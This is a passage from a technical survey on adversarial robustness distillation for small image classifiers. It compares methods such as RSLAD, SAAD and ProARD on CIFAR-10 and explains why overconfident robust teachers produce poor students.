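How much a student loses depends on what it is compared with. The gap in robustness between the student and its teacher is the robustness that did not transfer. The gap in robustness between the student and the same small network after adversarial training is the benefit of having a teacher. The gap in clean accuracy between the student and an undefended network of the same design is the accuracy given up for robustness. A student can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. All the results in this section come from photographs or handwritten digits, not radar images.

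### Three measures on the same students

Zi and colleagues trained the same two small networks in several ways and tested every version with AutoAttack, so their results allow all three comparisons. The teacher for RSLAD on CIFAR-10 was a WideResNet-34-10 with 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
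|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.65% | 0% | 92.95% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.38% | 45.83% | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.40% | 50.17% |

Subtraction gives the three measures. The next table adds CIFAR-100, where the teacher was a WideResNet-70-16 with 30.03% robust accuracy.

| Measure, in percentage points | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
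|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy below the teacher | 1.59 | 2.91 | 3.33 | 3.91 |
| Robust accuracy above adversarial training | 5.66 | 3.85 | 4.91 | 1.41 |
| Robust accuracy above TRADES | 2.26 | 3.00 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| Clean accuracy below ordinary training | 11.27 | 9.55 | 17.81 | 15.61 |

The drop in clean accuracy is by far the largest of these numbers. The ordinary ResNet-18 misclassifies 535 of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and the distilled one misclassifies 1,662, about three times as many. Adversarial training without a teacher gives ResNet-18 exactly the same clean accuracy as distillation does, so distillation is not the cause of the drop. RSLAD's clean accuracy is higher than that of TRADES, by 1.45 points for ResNet-18 and 2.83 for MobileNetV2.

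RSLAD's gain in robustness depends heavily on the baseline. For ResNet-18, the gain is 5.66 points over plain adversarial training but only 2.26 over TRADES, which is the fairer comparison because TRADES also needs no teacher. RSLAD also trained for 300 passes through the data, against 100 for TRADES. When Zi and colleagues gave TRADES 300 passes, it reached 49.50%, and RSLAD's lead shrank to 1.99 points.

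Longer training lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training to 44.73%. The cause is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The figures in the table come from the point in each run where the network did best under PGD. By the end of its run, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had dropped from 45.83% to 43.64%, while the RSLAD student had dropped only from 51.49% to 51.32%. Part of this teacher's benefit is therefore that a developer does not need to stop training at exactly the right moment.

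The gap between teacher and student is small partly because the teacher was only 3.85 points more robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. RSLAD closed about three fifths of that difference, and most of the improvement did not require a large teacher. When Zi and colleagues used the TRADES-trained ResNet-18 itself as the teacher, a second ResNet-18 reached 50.75%, which is 1.52 points above its teacher. Replacing that teacher with the WideResNet added another 0.74 points.

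### Why robustness needs capacity

A network needs more capacity to classify images correctly under attack, because the attack leaves less room for its decision boundaries. Suppose a single pixel decides the class, and the training set has a truck at brightness 100, a ship at 120 and another truck at 140. Without an attack, the first boundary can go anywhere between 100 and 120, and the second anywhere between 120 and 140. If an attacker can change the pixel by up to 8, the network must also classify everything from 92 to 108 as a truck, 112 to 128 as a ship and 132 to 148 as a truck. The first boundary now has to fall between 108 and 112, and the second between 128 and 132, so each has a range of 4 brightness levels instead of 20. In a real image, this narrowing happens across thousands of pixel values at once.

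Mądry and colleagues used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, to test the effect of network capacity. Their smallest network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and they repeatedly doubled these numbers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. A constant answer is a reasonable solution to the training problem, because no perturbation can change it. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or 2.30, with or without an attack. If a network classifies clean images well but an attacker can reduce its probability for the correct digit to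 1%, its loss on the attacked images is 4.61. Training therefore favours the constant answer when a network is too small to resist the attack.

The loss on attacked images fell as capacity grew. Mądry and colleagues saw the same trend on CIFAR-10 when they made the layers of a ResNet ten times wider. Even with ordinary training, the larger networks resisted single-step attacks better, but they did not resist PGD any better.

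MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 are far larger than the digit networks that collapsed, and both learn useful robust classifiers. ResNet-18 has about five times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, but the extra size matters surprisingly little. After plain adversarial training, ResNet-18 is half a point less robust on CIFAR-10 and almost three points less robust on CIFAR-100. It leads by 2.06 points with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and by 1.32 with RSLAD. Design and training method can outweigh a fivefold difference in size. In one radar experiment, discussed under pruning and quantization, a 1 MB network was more robust than a 228 MB one.

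### Images that a small network fails to learn

Average accuracy does not show whether a small network fails on the same images each time it is trained. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for such images among the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, using ten random starting points for each of six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They took each network's checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and attacked it on every training image with ten-step PGD.

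An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under this attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. The networks disagree on the remaining images.

| Architecture | Unlearnable | Share of training set | Learnable | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 | 22,884 |
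| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 | 32,044 |

In the paper's results, WideResNet-34-10 has the same unlearnable and learnable counts on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, so one pair is probably a copying error. The trend holds without that row. MobileNetV2 has more than five times as many unlearnable images as WideResNet-28-10, and nearly nine times as many on CIFAR-100 (14,727 against 1,652).

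For most of the images that defeat the small networks, some larger network gives the correct class under attack, so these images are not mislabelled or too blurred to recognise. This is good evidence that architecture limits what a network can learn robustly. Lee and Chung also reconstructed images from the last internal layer of a ResNet-18. In their examples, learnable images were recognisable, while unlearnable ones came out as noise or distorted shapes.

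The size of the set also depends on how much the attacker may change. For ResNet-18 it grows quickly with the perturbation budget:

| Budget | Unlearnable images for ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 |
| 4/255 | 642 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 |

A ResNet-18 has enough capacity to handle almost every training image at perturbations of 2/255. A developer who expects only very small perturbations therefore has much less reason to worry about the network's size.

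A network can still fit the images called "unlearnable". Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the 5,217 images and ran adversarial training past its peak. The ResNet-18 eventually predicted the shuffled labels for nearly all of them, even under attack. Its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels. The network had the capacity to memorise these images, but memorising them did not help it classify new ones. The next section covers a theory of why some robust teachers fail, which builds on this observation.

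The number of unlearnable images depends on the training method as well as the network's capacity. Moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 reduced it from 8,360 to 2,608 with plain adversarial training, but only from 10,464 to 9,682 with ARD and one particular teacher. Some of the drop under plain adversarial training may come from large networks memorising training images before their test accuracy peaks. Counting only the images that all 60 networks fail on also makes the totals specific to these six methods, since each added method can only shrink the set.

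The unlearnable images account for only part of a student's errors. In one of Lee and Chung's runs, a ResNet-18 trained with ARD finished with robust accuracy under PGD of 76.40% on training images and 54.14% on test images. It therefore failed on about 24% of the training images and 46% of the test images, so roughly half of its test failures come from not generalising to new images. More training data might reduce those failures without any increase in capacity.

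### What size and data add

Two studies have measured how robust accuracy grows with the resources spent on training. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They used WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters and varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and other settings. Some runs also included a million generated images. The group then fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of training computation:

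accuracy = C · (computation)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only about 1.023, which would raise a network from 60% to about 61.4%. But electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation.

How a developer uses computation matters more than the total amount. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a model to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. The three most informative settings were the use of generated images, the loss function and the number of parameters. Accuracy varied a lot with the choice of loss when training used no generated images. Adding them made the loss matter less and network size matter more.

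Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects of size and data in 2024. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results, and B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The formula implies that a small network's size limits how low its loss can go, because more data shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. For a large network trained on few images, the second term sets the limit instead.

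Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. Training computation is proportional to N times D, so the smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images. The extra training is worthwhile for an on-board recogniser because it happens once, while the smaller network saves computation on every image the device processes.

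More images can make up for a smaller N only until the first term has grown by more than the entire second term. MobileNetV2, with 2.3 million parameters, is smaller than any network in the study and has a different design, so the formula can't show whether it is past that limit. ResNet-18 is within the study's size range, but it is not a WideResNet either.

Progress has slowed for large networks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44%, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 71% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues set the current record of 73.71% in 2024, using 500 million training images. By their formula, reaching the estimated human level of about 90% would take roughly 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 then-current data-centre chips.

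### The widening gap between teacher and student

Students have gained much less robustness than the best large networks. A ResNet-18 reached 51.49% with RSLAD in 2021 and 52.46% with CGARD in 2026. Stronger teachers have been available throughout that period, but using them has not made students correspondingly more robust.

Lee and Chung (2025) tested several of these teachers in an earlier paper, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, with RSLAD and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The table combines their results with two from Zi and colleagues, whose teachers had 53.08% and 57.20% robust accuracy.

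| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | ResNet-18 student, AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 1.59 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 4.73 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% | 6.93 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 22.30 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 13.26 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 29.64 |

The gap between teacher and student grew by about 28 points from the weakest teacher to the strongest. The teacher's improvement accounts for 20.63 of these points and the student's decline for 7.42. The strongest teacher's student also did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 49.23% in tests by Zi and colleagues. A wide gap can therefore mean either that the teacher is better and the student is no worse, or that the teacher has made the student worse. Distinguishing the two requires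 a comparison with the same network trained without a teacher.

A network the size of ResNet-18 can get well beyond 53% robust accuracy. The list of public models that Lee and Chung used in 2026 includes a standard ResNet-18 with 55.54% and a close variant with 58.50%, both trained with generated images. The variant also has 87.35% clean accuracy, about four points more than the RSLAD student. At least five or six points of the gap are therefore not due to network size. The rest may be, but nobody has established how robust a network of this size could become with enough data.

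### One network with students of many sizes

A developer who supplies several kinds of drone or vehicle may need a different student for each onboard computer. The methods described so far require a separate training run for each student. In *ProARD* (progressive adversarial robustness distillation), Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) instead train one large network from which they can cut out students of many sizes.

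A student can have fewer layers in each stage than the large network, fewer channels in each layer, or a narrower middle layer in each block. In the version based on MobileNet, filter size varies instead of layer width. These options give more than 10^19 possible students. They all share the large network's weights, so an update to one student also changes many others.

This sharing makes training difficult. When Mousavi and colleagues picked students at random from the start, the most accurate one they found was about 13 points less accurate on clean images than a ResNet-50 trained with TRADES. ProARD therefore introduces the smaller students gradually:

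1. Train the full network with TRADES for 300 passes through the data. It then serves as the teacher.
2. Distil students that differ only in width, or in filter size for MobileNet, for 120 passes.
3. Let the number of layers vary as well, for another 120 passes.
4. Let the middle layers vary too, for a final 120 passes.

Each distillation step uses the RSLAD loss. Compared with random selection, the gradual schedule raised the best student's clean accuracy by 13 points in the ResNet version and 10 in the MobileNet version. The most robust student gained 14 and 5 points, respectively.

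To choose a student for a given device, Mousavi and colleagues measure the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 students and train a small network to predict both from a student's dimensions. The network's typical error is under one percentage point. A search program then uses its predictions to find the best student within a compute limit, and that student needs no further training.

| Dataset and design | Method | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
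|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | RSLAD | 23.52 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ProARD | 24.94 | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | RSLAD | 4.21 | 81.2% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | ProARD | 5.28 | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | RSLAD | 23.71 | 55.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ProARD | 27.24 | 60.1% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | RSLAD | 4.33 | 54.9% | 28.7% |
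| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | ProARD | 5.41 | 55.3% | 27.8% |

ProARD roughly matches separate distillation in robustness, doing slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Its students have more parameters in every case, about 25% more for MobileNet, because the search limits computation but not memory. That could rule out the chosen student on a device with little working memory.

The robustness figures are probably somewhat high, since Mousavi and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD, not AutoAttack. Their RSLAD baseline also looks weak. Zi and colleagues got 54.24% from a ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack. That is about the same as ProARD's best student and higher than this ResNet-50, which has twice as many parameters as the ResNet-18.

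Mousavi and colleagues report that ProARD needs 60 times fewer GPU hours than RSLAD to supply 50 devices. That would mean the whole procedure takes less GPU time than one RSLAD run, although it includes 300 passes of adversarial training and 360 of distillation. The comparison may include training a new teacher for each RSLAD student, which is unnecessary because one teacher can train all 50. ProARD should still save a lot of GPU time for a developer with many different devices, since separate training takes longer with each one added. For a developer with only one or two, training each student separately is simpler and may take no more GPU time.

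## Why the most robust teacher can be a poor one

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the most robust teacher available often produces a worse student than a less robust teacher does, and sometimes a worse one than training with no teacher. Researchers first blamed the difference in size between the two networks, but later experiments suggest that the cause is the teacher's confidence about images that the student cannot learn to classify under attack. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, some comes from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes), and none comes from radar images.

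### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, WideResNet-34-10 (the usual choice), WideResNet-34-20 and WideResNet-70-16. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack was highest with the WideResNet-34-10 and lower with the two larger teachers, even though the largest was about four points more robust than the WideResNet-34-10. With teachers smaller than the WideResNet-34-10, the student could be more robust than its teacher.

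Zi and colleagues called this rise and fall "robust saturation." They attributed the fall to the teacher becoming too complex for the student to learn from, so they recommended a moderately large teacher.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of teacher size from that of training, though. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller teachers themselves with TRADES, but took the two largest from another group that had used a different recipe. The student's robustness began to fall at the switch from their own teachers to the other group's.

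### Teachers of equal size and very different students

Lee and Chung tested the capacity explanation with 15 public teachers from RobustBench, using six distillation methods and a ResNet-18 student. The table gives their RSLAD results for 11 of the teachers, in order of size.

| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.33% |
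| ResNet-18 variant | 13 | 58.50% | 46.61% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 59.53% | 49.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 61.55% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 67.73% | 49.07% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 65.87% | 48.89% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 70.69% | 47.38% |
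| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 44.07% |

The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same number of parameters, yet their students range from 41.08% to 49.56%. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as its student, so there is no capacity gap, but that student reached only 45.33%. A WideResNet-70-16 teacher with 24 times as many parameters as the student produced one with 50.94%.

The teacher's own robustness is no better at predicting the student's. Eight of the ten less robust teachers in the table produced a more robust student than the most robust teacher did, and the most robust student came from a teacher almost 17 points less robust than that one. A ResNet-18 that Lee and Chung trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, which is higher than the students of four of these 11 teachers.

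### Overconfident soft labels

What the poor teachers have in common is extreme confidence. Lee and Chung measured this with entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class:

H(p) = − Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over the classes. A soft label of 70% truck, 25% automobile and 5% ship has an entropy of 0.75, while one of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11. With ten classes, the entropy is highest when every class gets 10%, at ln 10, or 2.30.

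Lee and Chung altered the training images to fool the student, then gave them to the teachers. The poor teachers stayed almost certain of the correct class. The entropy of the good teachers' predictions varied widely, although they usually chose the correct class too. A robust teacher is rarely wrong even when it is uncertain. The two poor teachers they examined more closely were each least certain about a fifth of the images, and still classified more than 94% of those correctly.

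A near-certain soft label is almost the same as a hard label, so it removes much of the benefit of distillation. Students of the overconfident teachers also showed severe robust overfitting. Their accuracy on attacked test images peaked about halfway through training and then fell by five to seven points.

### Adversarial variance

To connect confidence with overfitting, Lee and Chung split the student's expected loss on attacked test images into three parts:

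E[ CE(y, ŷ) ] = E[ −y · log y ] + E[ y · log(y / ȳ) ] + E[ KL(ȳ ‖ ŷ) ]

Here y is the true label, and ŷ is a student's output on an adversarial image generated against that student. Students trained on different samples of the data give different outputs, and ȳ is the geometric mean of those outputs, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

The first term is noise in the labels, which is zero for hard labels. The second is adversarial bias, the error of the average student. The third is adversarial variance, which measures how much individual students differ from that average. High variance means a student's predictions under attack depend heavily on which images it was trained on.

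Suppose two students classify attacked versions of a truck photograph as either truck or ship. One assigns truck a probability of 80% and the other 20%. The geometric mean of their predictions, rescaled to sum to 100%, is 50% for each class. The bias is ln(1/0.5), or 0.693, and the variance is 0.223, which add up to the students' average loss of 0.916.

Lee and Chung estimated the variance by splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into two random halves, distilling a student on each half and comparing the students' outputs under attack. They then repeated this with a new split. The students of the overconfident teachers had much higher variance. Using more, smaller subsets raised all the estimates but did not change the ranking of the teachers.

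Teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so comparing them cannot prove that confidence is the cause. Lee and Chung also ran an experiment in which only the labels changed. They took a good teacher, the WideResNet-70-16 with 64.20% robust accuracy, and mixed increasing amounts of the hard label into its outputs. The student's adversarial variance rose steadily with the share of hard label, and overfitting also increased, which is good evidence that sharper labels cause both.

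### Attacks that move the student but not the teacher

Lee and Chung next asked why some teachers remain so certain on the student's attacked images. They call an image a transferable adversarial sample if the student's attack affects the teacher in much the same way as the teacher's own worst attack:

KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x) ) ≥ KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T) )

The perturbation δ_S comes from attacking the student, and δ_T comes from attacking the teacher. The condition holds when the teacher's output on the image perturbed by δ_S is at least as close to its output on the image perturbed by δ_T as to its output on the clean image. The teacher does not have to misclassify the image for the condition to hold.

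The share of transferable images differs greatly among teachers and follows the other measures closely:

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student's fall from its peak, in points (PGD) | Adversarial variance | Transferable training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 0.20 | 0.027 | 68% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 5.44 | 0.083 | 20% |
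| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 7.01 | 0.306 | 15% |

This share also separates the good teachers from the poor ones among the four WideResNet-28-10 models, which are all the same size. The two with good students had shares of 65% and 54%, and the two with poor students had 22% and 15%.

Lee and Chung also trained a student on all the images for 90 passes, then continued training on either the transferable or the non-transferable ones alone. Only the non-transferable images led to higher variance and severe overfitting.

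RSLAD, the method behind these figures, queries the teacher only on clean images, so the teacher's response to the student's attack never enters the loss. In RSLAD, the share of transferable images can therefore only be a marker of some other property of the teacher, such as its confidence. Lee and Chung described the shortage of transferable images as the primary cause of failure, which is too strong a claim for RSLAD. In their 2026 paper, they call the shortage a symptom.

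### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

The remedy that Lee and Chung propose is sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), which gives each training image a weight equal to the teacher's entropy on the attacked version:

L = (1/N) · Σ H( T(x′ᵢ) ) · L_AD(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

L_AD is the loss of an existing distillation method, here AdaAD combined with IGDM. If the teacher assigns class probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to one attacked image and 98%, 1% and 1% to another, the first image counts nearly seven times as much. Images on which the teacher is almost certain have almost no influence.

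SAAD uses entropy because checking an image's transferability directly would require a separate attack on the large teacher. Lee and Chung support this choice with a lower bound on transferability, the teacher's entropy plus ln m, where m is the smallest class probability under the teacher's own attack. They acknowledge that the bound can be useless for confident teachers, but it is never positive for any teacher, because with C classes the entropy is at most ln C and ln m is at most −ln C. The case for using entropy is therefore empirical. In one test, a randomly chosen transferable image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

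With the strongest teacher, SAAD produced a ResNet-18 with 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Student and dataset | TRADES, no teacher | RSLAD | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.46% | 44.42% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 46.50% | 42.56% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.32% | 22.66% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| ResNet-18 variant, Tiny-ImageNet | 13.33% | 21.42% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

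The CIFAR-10 teacher is the WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet teachers have 42.66% and 31.30%.

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the fall from the peak was 0.93 points with SAAD, compared with 5.44 with RSLAD, and SAAD more than halved the adversarial variance. Weighting by the teacher's entropy on clean images worked less well, at 48.11%, so the teacher's behaviour under attack carries extra information. A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student on clean images, mainly those with little weight in SAAD. It raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

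Part of SAAD's lead comes from averaging the student's weights over the second half of training, which reduces overfitting by itself. The other methods in the table do not do this. When Lee and Chung applied averaging to every method, using the WideResNet-28-10 teacher with 63.38%, IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, compared with 50.35% for SAAD. The weighting and SAAD's other changes therefore account for about 2.2 points of the original 5.6-point lead.

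Even with SAAD, the strongest teacher is not the best choice. With the WideResNet-34-10 teacher at 56.94%, plain RSLAD gave 52.21% and IGDM gave 53.45%, both well above SAAD's 50.34%. With a good teacher, a WideResNet-34-20, SAAD roughly matched IGDM (52.69% against 52.55%). SAAD is most useful when a developer cannot switch to another teacher.

SAAD trains about four times as fast as AdaAD because it computes the teacher's gradient once per image and uses a linear approximation for the remaining attack steps. It is still less than half as fast as RSLAD and needs more than five times as much graphics memory.

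### A theory of the failure

These experiments link confidence to overfitting but do not explain why a correct, confident label should harm the student. Lee and Chung (2026) give a mathematical account that builds on the robustly unlearnable set, the training images that a small architecture consistently fails to classify under attack.

The model has two classes and divides each image into patches. One patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. The signal is a feature u in learnable images and a different feature v in unlearnable ones. Both features are genuine and robust, but the student can use only u because it cannot detect v.

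Both teachers are confident and correct on learnable images. The "good" teacher ignores v, so it gives each class 50% on an unlearnable image. The "bad" teacher uses v and is confident on those images too, so it is the better classifier and is bad only for this student.

The failure then develops in four steps:

1. The student learns u early in training. Its loss on learnable images becomes small, and those images stop changing its weights much.
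2. The unlearnable images continue to affect training. The push on the student's score for the correct class is the teacher's probability minus the student's. The student sees no signal and starts near 50%. Under the good teacher the push is close to zero, while under the bad teacher it is nearly 0.5, practically the same as under a hard label.
3. Under the bad teacher, the student has to become more confident without being able to use v. The only other thing that distinguishes an unlearnable image is its noise, so the student memorises the noise.
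4. An attacker can now add the memorised noise pattern to a new image. The student responds to it so strongly that it overrides u, even in images that the student would otherwise classify robustly.

Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student learns u under either teacher. Its error on attacked test images approaches zero with the good teacher as the number of dimensions grows, but stays at about one half or more with the bad one, which is no better than guessing between two classes. A companion theorem shows that the error of a model adversarially trained without a teacher also approaches zero if every training image is learnable, but that a few unlearnable images are enough to cause the same failure.

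### What the theory leaves out

Lee and Chung's proof uses a two-layer student and assumes that it cannot learn v, by fixing the relevant weights at zero throughout training. The theory therefore does not show that a small network must fail to learn some features. A real student may learn a difficult feature only partly or late in training.

Another restriction is that attacks during training can change only the signal patch, whereas attacks in the final test can change the whole input. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under such favourable conditions must come from the teacher's labels. But training attacks that also changed the noise patches would disrupt the patterns the student is memorising, so the restriction may make memorisation easier than it is in practice.

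The proof assumes conditions that CIFAR-10 does not meet. The number of dimensions must be at least roughly the square of the number of training images, which would be 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. The proof also covers only a handful of unlearnable images, whereas about a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for ResNet-18. These conditions may be stricter than necessary, since the predicted pattern also appeared in a simulation with 200 training examples and 100 dimensions.

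The theory also does not fully explain why a teacher with the same architecture as the student can be a poor one. In another experiment, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 and used two versions of it to teach new ResNet-18s. The version from its most robust point reduced overfitting in the students, while the overfitted version from the end of training increased it. Neither teacher could represent anything that the student could not. The overfitted one had probably become confident by memorising images. Overconfident labels therefore seem to cause harm whatever makes the teacher confident, and features that the student cannot represent are only one possible cause.

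### Tests on photographs

Lee and Chung tested the mechanism by building CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the share rose, robust test accuracy fell for a ResNet-18 with no teacher and for one taught by the overconfident WideResNet-28-10, but stayed stable for one taught by the WideResNet-34-10. That last student also never reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which fits the prediction that a good teacher lets the student ignore images it cannot learn.

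Lee and Chung also shuffled the labels of learnable images. This severely reduced robust test accuracy, whereas shuffling the labels of the same number of unlearnable images had barely changed it.

The way robustness disappears also matches the theory. In plain adversarial training, about 10% of the test images were robust at the network's best point but not at the end of training. The final network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly when they were unaltered. It had kept the useful features but had become more sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

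Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students by five distillation methods with two teachers to see whether the choice of method matters. The low-entropy teacher was a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.10% robust accuracy and an average entropy of 0.059 on unlearnable images. The high-entropy teacher was a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% robust accuracy and an average entropy of 1.882.

| Method | Student of the low-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | Student of the high-entropy teacher, AutoAttack |
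|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

Changing the teacher moved the average by 9.9 points. The best and worst methods differed by at most 5.5 points with the same teacher, so the teacher mattered more than the method. But the two teachers differ in size, design and training as well as entropy, so the comparison does not show how much of the 9.9 points is due to entropy.

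These are scores from the end of training, and stopping earlier would have helped the low-entropy teacher's students. Their accuracy under PGD averaged 42.46% at the end, 7.23 points below its peak. The high-entropy teacher's students finished at 54.97%, only 0.53 points below their peak. The gap between the two groups was therefore 12.5 points at the end and 5.8 at the peak. Keeping the best checkpoint removes about half of the gap, but the overconfident teacher is still clearly worse.

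The choice of teacher matters less when the perturbation is small. With four teachers and a perturbation budget of 8/255, students' robust accuracy ranged from 41.85% to 55.47%, in the same order as the teachers' entropy. At 2/255, it ranged only from 79.46% to 81.42%. The theory predicts this narrower range, because almost no images are unlearnable for a ResNet-18 at such a small budget.

### A rule for choosing a teacher

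The theory leads to a practical test that a developer can run before any distillation:

1. Train the student architecture with plain adversarial training and keep its most robust checkpoint.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies under PGD. They stand in for the unlearnable set, which would otherwise require dozens of training runs to identify.
3. Attack the network on those images and give the attacked images to each candidate teacher.
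4. Choose the teacher with the highest average entropy.

Lee and Chung applied the rule to 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers. The correlation between a teacher's entropy and its student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether they found the difficult images with plain adversarial training or with TRADES. The teacher's clean or robust accuracy did not predict which students would do well.

Preferring teachers with higher-entropy predictions works only among teachers that are already robust. A network that gave each of ten classes a probability of 10% would have the highest possible entropy and would teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung avoided this problem by considering only teachers more robust than the student could become without a teacher. A developer should apply the same filter. Where time allows, they should also distil from two or three of the top candidates, since most of the evidence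 for the rule comes from one dataset and one student architecture.

### Relaxing the match

Other researchers leave the teacher as it is and ask the student for a looser match. Yin, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, argue that KL divergence forces the student to copy exact probabilities, including the teacher's noise. Their method, SmaraAD, rewards the student for ranking the classes in the same order as the teacher. It measures agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

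ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of classes and dᵢ is the difference between the two networks' ranks for class i. If the teacher assigns truck, automobile and ship probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, a student that assigns them 60%, 30% and 10% already has a perfect score of 1 because the ranks match. An overconfident teacher therefore does not make the student more certain. Exact ranks have no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation. SmaraAD also trains the student to rely on the same regions of the image as the teacher.

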